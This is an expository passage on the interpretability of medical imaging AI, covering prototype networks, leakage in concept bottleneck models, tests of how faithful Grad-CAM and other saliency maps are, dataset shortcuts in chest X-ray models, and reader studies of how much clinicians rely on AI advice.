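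Even a real gap of 0.03 would be hard to interpret. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the black box may have inferred a woman's age from the density of her breast tissue, which would help it predict cancer. A model that relies only on the margin can't make that inference, so it may lose useful information about the patient along with the shortcuts.

Later results are mixed. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) found that ProtoPNet scored higher on most measures than ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, on breast masses. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes matching the accuracy of black boxes with truly interpretable models as an unresolved challenge. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tied each finding to a specific part of the image, so users can check where the model found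 it. Their model performed about as well as ordinary concept bottleneck models on medical benchmarks, but this doesn't show how it compares with a black box.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prototype models in medical imaging and reports that several match black boxes on their benchmarks, but with more complicated designs and training. In one of its two examples, developers combined a prototype network with a conventional one, so part of each prediction came from a black box. Le and colleagues want developers to compare each new model with the same network without its prototypes, trained on the same data with the same effort, because otherwise nobody can tell what the prototypes improved or made worse.

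These results support Rudin's claim that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. They come mostly from tasks in which clinicians already knew what to look for, such as bone spurs or spiculated margins.

### When the network's similarity is not the radiologist's

A prototype network measures similarity between lists of 512 numbers, while a radiologist judges similarity by eye. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) showed that the two can disagree. Specially made noise and JPEG compression artefacts both led ProtoPNet to make incoherent comparisons. In a hospital, the network might match a mass to a spiculated prototype partly because the same software had compressed both images. A radiologist shown the two masses side by side would naturally look for a resemblance between the tissues.

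The displayed patch may also be misleading. Le and colleagues explain that each cell in a deep network's grid usually draws on a much wider area of the image than the patch shows. Developers can restrict that area, but they must do so deliberately.

A readable design does not prevent shortcuts either. Barnett and colleagues' first attempt, with the original ProtoPNet, was accurate on validation images but relied on regions that had nothing to do with the margin. To fix this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. The final model had 94% of its most strongly highlighted area within the lesion, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet, but only 41% on the parts of the margin the radiologist had marked.

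The readable design did help them to notice the problem, and it can make repairs easier. Le and colleagues describe PIP-Net, a prototype-based model for skin photographs and bone X-rays that lets people find and switch off prototypes that represent shortcuts. An ordinary network has no prototypes to switch off when a developer finds a shortcut.

### Findings that carry hidden information

Suppose developers train a concept bottleneck model to estimate findings and predict cancer at the same time. Because the training rewards whatever improves the prediction, the network might learn to score a spiculated margin at 0.93 instead of 0.90 when the mammogram comes from a clinic that sees many cancers. The radiologist would see a believable 0.93, but the score would also contain information about the clinic, an effect researchers call leakage.

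*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate findings can leak extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration of this with handwritten digits. Researchers arranged the labels so that knowing the true concepts would not help predict the answer, but the model's fractional scores still carried information about it.

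Leakage undermines the corrections that make these models attractive. Koh and colleagues trained one version to strongly prioritise predicting the arthritis grade over predicting the findings. When they replaced its estimated findings with the correct ones, its grades became slightly less accurate.

Developers could round every finding to 0 or 1, but this would discard the model's uncertainty about a borderline margin. They could also train the two steps separately, as Barnett and colleagues did to keep the cancer labels from influencing the margin scores. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* notes that leakage can occur even when developers train the steps one after the other.

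The chosen findings may also omit relevant information. Developers can add a direct path from the image to the diagnosis, but that path may carry the same information as a finding, so correcting the finding no longer reliably has its full effect on the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a path can make predictions substantially worse.

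Researchers can at least measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores for how much more information each estimated finding carries about the diagnosis and the other findings than the true finding would. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the findings among the training images, so that they no longer match the images, and retrains the model. If the new model still predicts well, the information must be coming through some other route. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier "label-free" model, built without human labels for the findings, leaked strongly.

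### Who labels the findings

Human labels are expensive, so developers try to do without them. Koh and colleagues needed labels for all ten findings on the knee X-rays used in training, as well as the arthritis grade. However, one version of their model needed only about a quarter of the images to match the standard network, which offset some of the labelling cost.

The margin labels used by Barnett and colleagues also reflect the judgement of a single radiologist. Their model agreed with that radiologist fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In earlier studies, agreement between radiologists ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. A different radiologist might therefore correct a margin that the first would have left alone.

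*AnyBottle* (2026) avoids human labels by training a concept bottleneck to match a black box and using an automated agent to name the concepts. The paper warns that the bottleneck may reproduce the black box's shortcuts instead of exposing them, and recommends that people review the names before anyone uses the model for important decisions. A hospital that replaced the black box with the bottleneck would have a model with an intermediate step that people can read. If it kept the black box and displayed the bottleneck as an explanation, that explanation would be the kind of imitation that Rudin objects to.

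For some tasks, such as estimating future cancer risk from a normal-looking mammogram, radiologists have no visible abnormality to label. A prototype network could still display the patches it had matched, but a radiologist would see only ordinary tissue in both.

### Five questions for a prototype model

Le and colleagues found 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging and examined 101 in detail. Only 26 of these explained predictions by showing image parts or whole cases. In the other 75, the prototypes either served other purposes, such as reducing the number of labelled images needed, or remained lists of numbers that nobody could interpret. The survey proposes five questions for evaluating prototype-based explanations, which the tests below apply to software that classifies breast masses.

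| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| If the model also uses other information, how much do the prototypes contribute? | Turn off the prototype part and see how far the prediction changes |
| Does the prototype respond to the highlighted region? | Hide the spiculated edge and see whether the similarity falls |
| Does the prototype affect the prediction? | Remove the prototype and see whether the probability of cancer changes |
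| Does the prototype mean something clinically? | Ask radiologists to rate it or compare it with their own markings |
| Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? | Run a reader study |

A model can pass one test of interpretability and fail another. A prototype might respond to a spiculated edge but have so little weight that it barely affects the prediction. Another might be faithful and clinically sensible without helping anyone make a better decision.

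Only four of the 26 studies tested whether their explanations were faithful. One tested whether a prototype responded to the highlighted region and three tested whether it affected the prediction, so none showed both. Most of the others showed a few hand-picked images, reported scores for the prototypes or checked whether the highlighted areas overlapped lesions that experts had marked. Barnett and colleagues' 94% comes from an overlap check, so it shows that the model used the right part of the image, but not that it recognised spicules there.

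Only two of the studies that Le and colleagues reviewed tested the explanations with people. The participants in one were a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound scans. Le and colleagues may have missed other such tests, because for classification and segmentation they examined in detail only studies that introduced a new prototype design. This would exclude a study in which radiologists tried out an existing prototype model.

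## Do heat maps show what the model used?

Most researchers still explain medical imaging models with post-hoc methods, which usually produce a heat map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak and colleagues call the saliency map the most widely used XAI method in radiology. If the map over the woman's right lung is faithful to the model, the radiologist can use it to check the score of 0.90. If it isn't, the radiologist may only be checking whether the software highlights the place where she would look.

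### How Grad-CAM draws a map

The best-known heat map method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It starts with the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer. Each map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then calculates gradients, which measure how much the score that the network converts into a probability would change if one value in a feature map rose slightly.

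1. For each feature map A_k, average the gradients over its N cells to get a weight:

α_k = (1/N) × Σ ∂z/∂A_k(i, j)

2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace any negative total with zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

A toy network has two feature maps, each two cells by two. Its input is an X-ray of another patient, who has a dense area in the upper right lung and an enlarged heart. Radiologists view an X-ray as if facing the patient, so the right lung is on the left of the picture. Feature map 1 responds to dense lung and has an average gradient of 0.5. Feature map 2 responds to the enlarged heart, which suggests heart failure rather than pneumonia, and has an average gradient of −0.25.

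| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (dense lung) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 (enlarged heart) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Multiplied by −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heart counted against pneumonia almost as strongly as the dense lung counted for it, but the finished map doesn't show the heart. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values to mark only the regions that raise the score for one answer. Without this step, their maps sometimes extended beyond the object and located it less well. Dropping those values makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but a radiologist choosing between pneumonia and heart failure also needs to see the evidence against pneumonia.

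Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the toy case the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map has 1.5 at the bottom right and zero everywhere else. A radiologist who saw both maps would know that the network had used the heart as well as the lung.

The map is also coarse, although its smooth colours hide this. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. A chest X-ray covers an area roughly 35 cm wide, so each cell would span about 2.5 cm, and a 7 mm nodule would take up a small part of one cell.

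The colours usually show relative values. Software commonly scales each map so that its strongest cell is red, whatever that cell's value, so a map for pneumonia can look just as bright when the model's pneumonia score is 0.05 as when it is 0.90.

Grad-CAM's weights match the network's own arithmetic more closely in some designs than in others. If a network averages each feature map and then adds up the averages using fixed weights, Grad-CAM recovers those weights. If a network has further layers after the feature maps, the average gradient is only an approximation. When a feature raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

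### Methods that change the image

Other methods alter the image without examining the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the model's score falls. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP, based on game theory, gives each region its average contribution across combinations.

Suppose the network gives the woman's X-ray a score of 0.10 when software hides both the white patch and the wire from her heart monitor. The score is 0.60 when only the patch is visible, 0.30 when only the wire is visible, and 0.90 when both are. The patch adds 0.50 if uncovered first and 0.60 if uncovered second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 0.55. The wire adds 0.20 or 0.30, so it gets 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.80. This explanation would show the radiologist that the wire raised the score,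 when it should contribute nothing.

These methods have a more direct link to the model's behaviour than Grad-CAM because they use the network's own output scores. But those scores are computed for X-rays with pieces missing, which are unlike anything in the network's training. The colour used to fill the gaps can also change the map, since a black square in the lung resembles air and a white one resembles consolidation. Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice, such as a similar white patch in each lung, because covering only one may leave the score unchanged. Durak and colleagues add that LIME is sensitive to its settings and can need a lot of computing. Grad-CAM needs only one pass through the network and part of a pass back.

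### Four tests

A radiologist can't tell which of these maps is right by looking at them. Researchers have tested maps in four main ways.

One test of a heat map is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the last to the first. If the map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't depend on anything the network learned. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map could change a great deal and still be wrong about what the model used.

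**Deleting the marked pixels.** If a map is faithful, removing the region it marks should lower the score much more than removing other regions of the same size. Here are invented results for two maps of an X-ray with a score of 0.90:

| What researchers remove | Score afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth of the image that map A marks | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The tenth of the image that map B marks | 0.80 | 0.10 |
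| Random tenths of the image, on average | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Map A marks something the network depends on, while map B is barely better than chance. The comparison with random deletion is essential because any damage to an X-ray may lower the score.

Deleting the pixels a heat map marks can be a misleading test, because the network was not trained on damaged images. One answer is to delete the marked pixels from all the training images and train a new network on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this test. If the heat map marks the right pixels, accuracy should fall sharply as more of them are removed. The new network is familiar with images that have holes in them, but it may learn to use signs that the original network ignored.

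**Retraining.** Researchers train the same type of network twice from different random weights and compare the maps for the same X-ray. If the maps differ widely, a hospital could receive a different explanation after a routine update. This test is harder to interpret than the others because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different image features, and faithful maps should then differ.

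**Comparing the map with radiologists' outlines.** Radiologists draw around the disease, and researchers measure how well the map overlaps their drawing.

The overlap test is the easiest to understand, but it measures plausibility. The radiologist outlines the disease without knowing anything about the network. Suppose network A relies on the white patch and network B on traces of the portable machine. A method that simply marks dense areas of lung would score well for both, although its map would be wrong about B. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to every measure based on prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies measures of location under plausibility.

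*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, found that many researchers conflate an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning with its plausibility to people, or don't say which one they are assessing. Medical imaging has the same problem, since a paper can report that heat maps overlap well with lesions as evidence that they explain the model.

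### What the tests found between 2018 and 2022

Selvaraju and colleagues had tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness themselves by comparing its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put every region in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, and three earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. This supported the claim that Grad-CAM was more faithful than those methods, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation.

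Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made the scrambling test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They tested several kinds of network on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Besides scrambling the weights, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, and did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looked the same for one of these networks as for a properly trained one, it could not be explaining how images relate to labels.

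Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which marks the pixels whose brightness most affects the score. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces detailed pictures, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed as the researchers destroyed the network. Guided Grad-CAM had narrowly beaten Grad-CAM in the earlier comparison with occlusion, at 0.261, so a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and fail another.

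Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank. Scrambling the model's weights changed the numbers in its map so much that positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye is unreliable. To show this, they used an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps.

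In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heat map methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung). They checked whether the maps matched radiologists' boxes or outlines, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were scrambled, and whether they stayed similar when the same network was retrained or a different type of network was used. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

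Arun and colleagues compared the heat maps' overlap scores with those of a very simple baseline. They averaged the radiologists' markings from the training and validation images into a single blurred picture and used it for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to find the disease. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map marks all the diseased pixels and no others.

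| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average picture for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat a picture made without any information about the patient when the condition was pneumonia. Pneumonia tends to appear in certain parts of the lungs, so a map can overlap well with an outline of it just by marking the usual places.

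XRAI, whose maps agreed best with radiologists, failed the scrambling test on both collections and was among the methods least dependent on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the test on both, but it located disease no better than the average picture. When Arun and colleagues retrained the network, the old and new XRAI maps for pneumothorax had a similarity of 0.643, where 1 means identical. This was the highest of the eight methods. The outlines from two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax had a similarity of 0.976.

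Some of Arun and colleagues' results also contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' scrambling test, but the plain gradient failed it for pneumothorax. They counted a pass when the map made after scrambling differed from the original as much as maps of two different patients usually differ, but Adebayo and colleagues used a different criterion. So a claim that a method "passed the sanity checks" means little without the measure, network and images used.

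*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) examined in more detail how well heat maps locate findings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 test X-rays, and three others did the same task as a human benchmark. The researchers compared seven saliency methods with the first two radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 24.0% worse than the benchmark radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often.

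The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small or irregular findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. For consolidation, its overlap was more than twice theirs, probably because consolidation can fill a large area, which suits a coarse map. Radiologists also disagree about where such areas end. On the less strict test of whether the map's hottest point fell inside the outline, Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists on any finding.

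The network could also be accurate while the maps were poor. It recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain that such a result is hard to interpret because the network may have used something other than the device, the map may have misrepresented what the network used, or both. An outline of the device can't show which explanation is right, because it contains no information about the network. Deleting the device from the image and checking the network's score might.

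### Tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some developers were applying the scrambling test to their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with a built-in map and checks that the map changes when the researchers randomise the classifier's weights. This is progress, although developers who test their own method have an interest in the result.

Grad-CAM, which medical researchers use as a standard comparison, has not done better. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a 2025 study, a radiologist with five years' experience rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from three collections of three-dimensional scans, without knowing which method had produced each map. The radiologist judged that 37 of them marked a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. The study proposed a rival method,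 used only one rater, and tested Grad-CAM on only one type of network. It also measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. Still, a map that misses the lesion can't help a radiologist find it, even if the map is faithful.

Different saliency methods also produce different maps of the same image. Durak and colleagues expect small differences, because Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP define importance in different ways. They are more worried when one method marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image. Radiologists are naturally inclined to believe the map that fits the clinical picture, which Durak and colleagues call confirmation bias. They recommend that the radiologist check validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make her own judgement about the patient.

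Agreement between two heat-map methods is weak evidence that a model's score is correct. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and XRAI mostly marked similar regions, both on X-rays the model had correctly called abnormal and on those it had wrongly called abnormal. A radiologist who trusted a score because the two maps agreed would have accepted some of the errors.

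Reviews from 2026 suggest that practice lags behind these findings. Rahman and colleagues surveyed about 409 studies of brain imaging and say that researchers often choose explanation methods without considering their known weaknesses. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review published in July, found far more studies on explainability than on fairness, privacy or uncertainty. It warns that common explanation methods can be unstable, that their output can change with how the image is prepared, and that this output does not prove a model safe.

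### Shortcuts that maps exposed, and shortcuts they hid

Heat maps can help developers find shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses. The Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

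Hospitals leave similar traces on X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 at the third institution. Ranking patients only by hospital, without the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed test set.

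To check that prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two sources.

| Pneumonia in the training data | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, third institution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The lopsided data made the network look much better in the usual kind of test and perform worse elsewhere.

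Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time for these two institutions. Its heat maps highlighted an obvious shortcut, the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to show left or right. But the network could also identify the source from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out on the heat maps only after the researchers subtracted the average across the image, which removed the evidence spread over the rest of it. A developer who relied on the map and cropped out the tokens would therefore not have fixed the problem.

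At Mount Sinai, a network could also tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later looked through the X-rays and found that the two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

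During the pandemic, researchers built many systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed a common approach, combining 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from publications and websites with more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources was therefore a clue to the diagnosis. When they tested the models on X-rays from Spain, predictive performance fell by half.

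Some of the heat maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Others highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. A hospital that had looked only at the lung maps could have concluded that the model had learned to recognise the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to form suspicions, then tested those suspicions by experiment. They swapped the left and right markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two collections were positioned differently. These experiments are much better evidence than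 a map because they show how the score changes when one thing in the image changes.

DeGrave and colleagues' results complicate the case for testing models instead of explaining them. A test at another hospital normally exposes a shortcut, since the clue is missing there. But the difference in patients' positions was present in both collections, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. A model that used these clues would keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital without having learned to recognise the disease. They conclude that developers need explanation methods as well as external tests before a model is used clinically.

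Some shortcuts can't appear on a heat map because they are properties of the whole image, such as its sharpness or contrast, and have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for them with networks called detectives, each limited to particular clues. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the clue is present in the data. The study found both sharpness and contrast clues in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A model that relied on sharpness would still produce a map with a red area somewhere, quite possibly in the lungs.

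### Changing the score without changing the map

Deliberate changes to an image can also alter a model's predictions without changing its saliency maps. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made subtle changes to chest X-rays and tested a commercial prototype without needing to know its internal workings. Its AUROC fell by 8.6% while the saliency maps stayed the same. Experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were correct less than 44.8% of the time.

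Researchers have also altered maps without changing the predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two early studies of such manipulation. Hospitals are more likely to encounter ordinary noise and compression than a deliberate attack, but a map that people can change independently of the prediction is poor evidence in a dispute.

In one demonstration of Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and the animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals, which the researchers presented as evidence that the method is robust. The result also means that a map can mark the right place for an answer to which the network gives almost no probability.

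### The danger of choosing the most convincing map

Jin and colleagues warned that choosing explanations by plausibility alone can make errors harder to notice. For example, suppose software is right about 400 X-rays and wrong about 100, and a company has to choose between two kinds of heat map.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing maps when the software is right | 380 of 400 | 340 of 400 |
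| Convincing maps when the software is wrong | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Convincing maps overall | 95% | 74% |

If a panel of radiologists were asked which maps look better, they would choose method A. But its maps would give them reason to doubt only 5 of the 100 errors, compared with 70 for method B. Method B would also cast doubt on 60 correct results, compared with 20 for method A. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes and how serious the errors are. Nobody can judge this from ratings that mix right and wrong cases.

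*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes the harm as deception. That harm could extend beyond a single case, because a radiologist who sees fifty sensible maps in a row may reasonably conclude that the software has learned anatomy and be slower to question it afterwards.

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats plausibility as a necessary condition for a valid explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) defends plausibility on the grounds that an explanation that conflicts with everything people know is no use to them, because they can't make sense of it. This is a fair point about how to present explanations, but selecting heat maps by plausibility would throw out the ones that expose shortcuts.

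Heat maps are easier to defend as a guide to where to look than as explanations. A radiologist with a long list of X-rays may want only that guidance. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how the network reached its score, and the right test is how well the heat map overlaps with radiologists' outlines. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* notes a related view that an approximate explanation can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task.

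Arun and colleagues accept the aim of locating disease but recommend a network trained for that task, which beat every saliency method in their comparison. Training one requires somebody to outline the disease on thousands of images, whereas software can compute a heat map for a network that learned only from labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For a rare disease, or at a hospital with few radiologists to spare, a rough heat map may be the only pointer available. The display would be accurate if it called the highlighted area a possible location and did not present it as the reason for the score.

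## Do image-based explanations change clinicians' decisions?

A radiologist can reach the right diagnosis using a heat map that misrepresents the model, for instance because it draws her eye to a white patch she had overlooked, or the wrong one by misreading a faithful map. Researchers can't learn how often either happens by testing the model alone, so they run reader studies with and without an explanation.

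### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In a hypothetical example, software reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 800 right. Radiologists who see only its answer correctly diagnose 95% of the X-rays it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. After the company adds a persuasive heat map, these figures become 97% and 30%.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (800 X-rays) | 760 correct (95%) | 776 correct (97%) |
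| Software wrong (200 X-rays) | 80 correct (40%) | 60 correct (30%) |
| All 1,000 X-rays | 840 correct (84.0%) | 836 correct (83.6%) |

With the map, the radiologists followed the software more often in both rows, whether it was right or wrong. This gained them 16 correct diagnoses and lost them 20, so the total fell by only four X-rays. A researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that the map made almost no difference, and one who used only X-rays that the software got right would have reported a clear success.

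In general, the share of correct diagnoses is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the software's own accuracy, a is the radiologists' accuracy when it is right and b is their accuracy when it is wrong. This map adds 2 points to a and takes 10 from b, so the gain and the loss cancel out when p is about 83%. If the software were right 90% of the time, the same map would raise accuracy from 89.5% to 90.3%. Researchers often include far more wrong answers than a hospital would tolerate, because they need enough of them to measure b. Their overall accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to a hospital. The separate figures for a and b carry over better, although radiologists who seldom see the software fail may check it less.

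The rate at which people follow the advice is no better as a summary. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two out of three cases and people who follow it in two out of three. They get every case right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but just one in three if they override it only when it is right.

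Researchers also have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Many compare clinicians who see both with clinicians who have no AI, so the prediction may account for most of any improvement.

### Rejecting correct advice about brain bleeds

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant went through the scans in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Some participants in Germany thought aloud or had their eye movements tracked.

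*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, meaning trainees and doctors from other specialties. The AI was right in 80% of cases, or about 40 of the 50 scans.

Radiologists and novices both relied on the AI inappropriately at times. They lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones, and they tended to reject right answers when they were very uncertain. The difference in accuracy is probably partly because the AI gave more right answers than wrong ones. For example, if an AI gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects one in ten of the right answers makes four mistakes, while a doctor who accepts three in ten of the wrong answers makes three.

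The published figures compare different things.

| Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct advice with annotations against no AI | Odds ratio 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | Correct advice with annotations against no AI | Up 0.15 on the rating scale (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Reading time | Correct advice with annotations against no AI | 1.81 seconds shorter (3.78 shorter to 0.16 longer) |
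| Perceived usefulness | Annotations against prediction alone | Up 0.12 on the rating scale (0.04 to 0.20) |

An odds ratio of 1.84 multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A doctor who gets 80% of scans right on her own has odds of 4 to 1, which would become 7.36 to 1, or 88%. A doctor who starts at 90% would rise to about 94%.

The first three rows measure the prediction and the annotations together. Only the last row isolates the annotations, and it records an opinion. The first three rows also leave out wrong advice, so they can't show whether the annotations made the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

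Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that contained a bleed. This is plausible because a doctor who can't decide whether a scan shows any blood may dismiss a "bleed detected" message on its own, but if the software marks a faint white streak, she can re-examine that spot. The software can't mark the absence of a bleed, which would explain why the benefit was concentrated in scans that had one. Even so, the researchers conclude that hospitals need more than current explanations to counter under-reliance.

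Novak (2026) suggests that AI assistance could help non-radiologists read head CT scans more safely and accurately. That conclusion is about the assistance as a whole, so it can't show what an explanation adds.

Other experiments confirm that under-reliance is common. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals completed six tasks, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays, giving their own answers before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and rejecting correct advice was the more frequent and more damaging mistake. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly.

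Radiologists who use imaging AI every day may have good reasons to reject its advice. If 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software finds 45 of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, it is right about roughly 95% of the scans, but more than half of its alarms are false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, and only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two people (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, which is when an explanation might have helped.

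### Boxes against comparison cases

A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in 2022. It recruited 220 physicians in the United States, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 worked in radiology and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. After looking at each X-ray, they saw advice from a fictional AI assistant, which they could accept, edit or reject. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

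One group saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the other saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the AI's proposed diagnosis.

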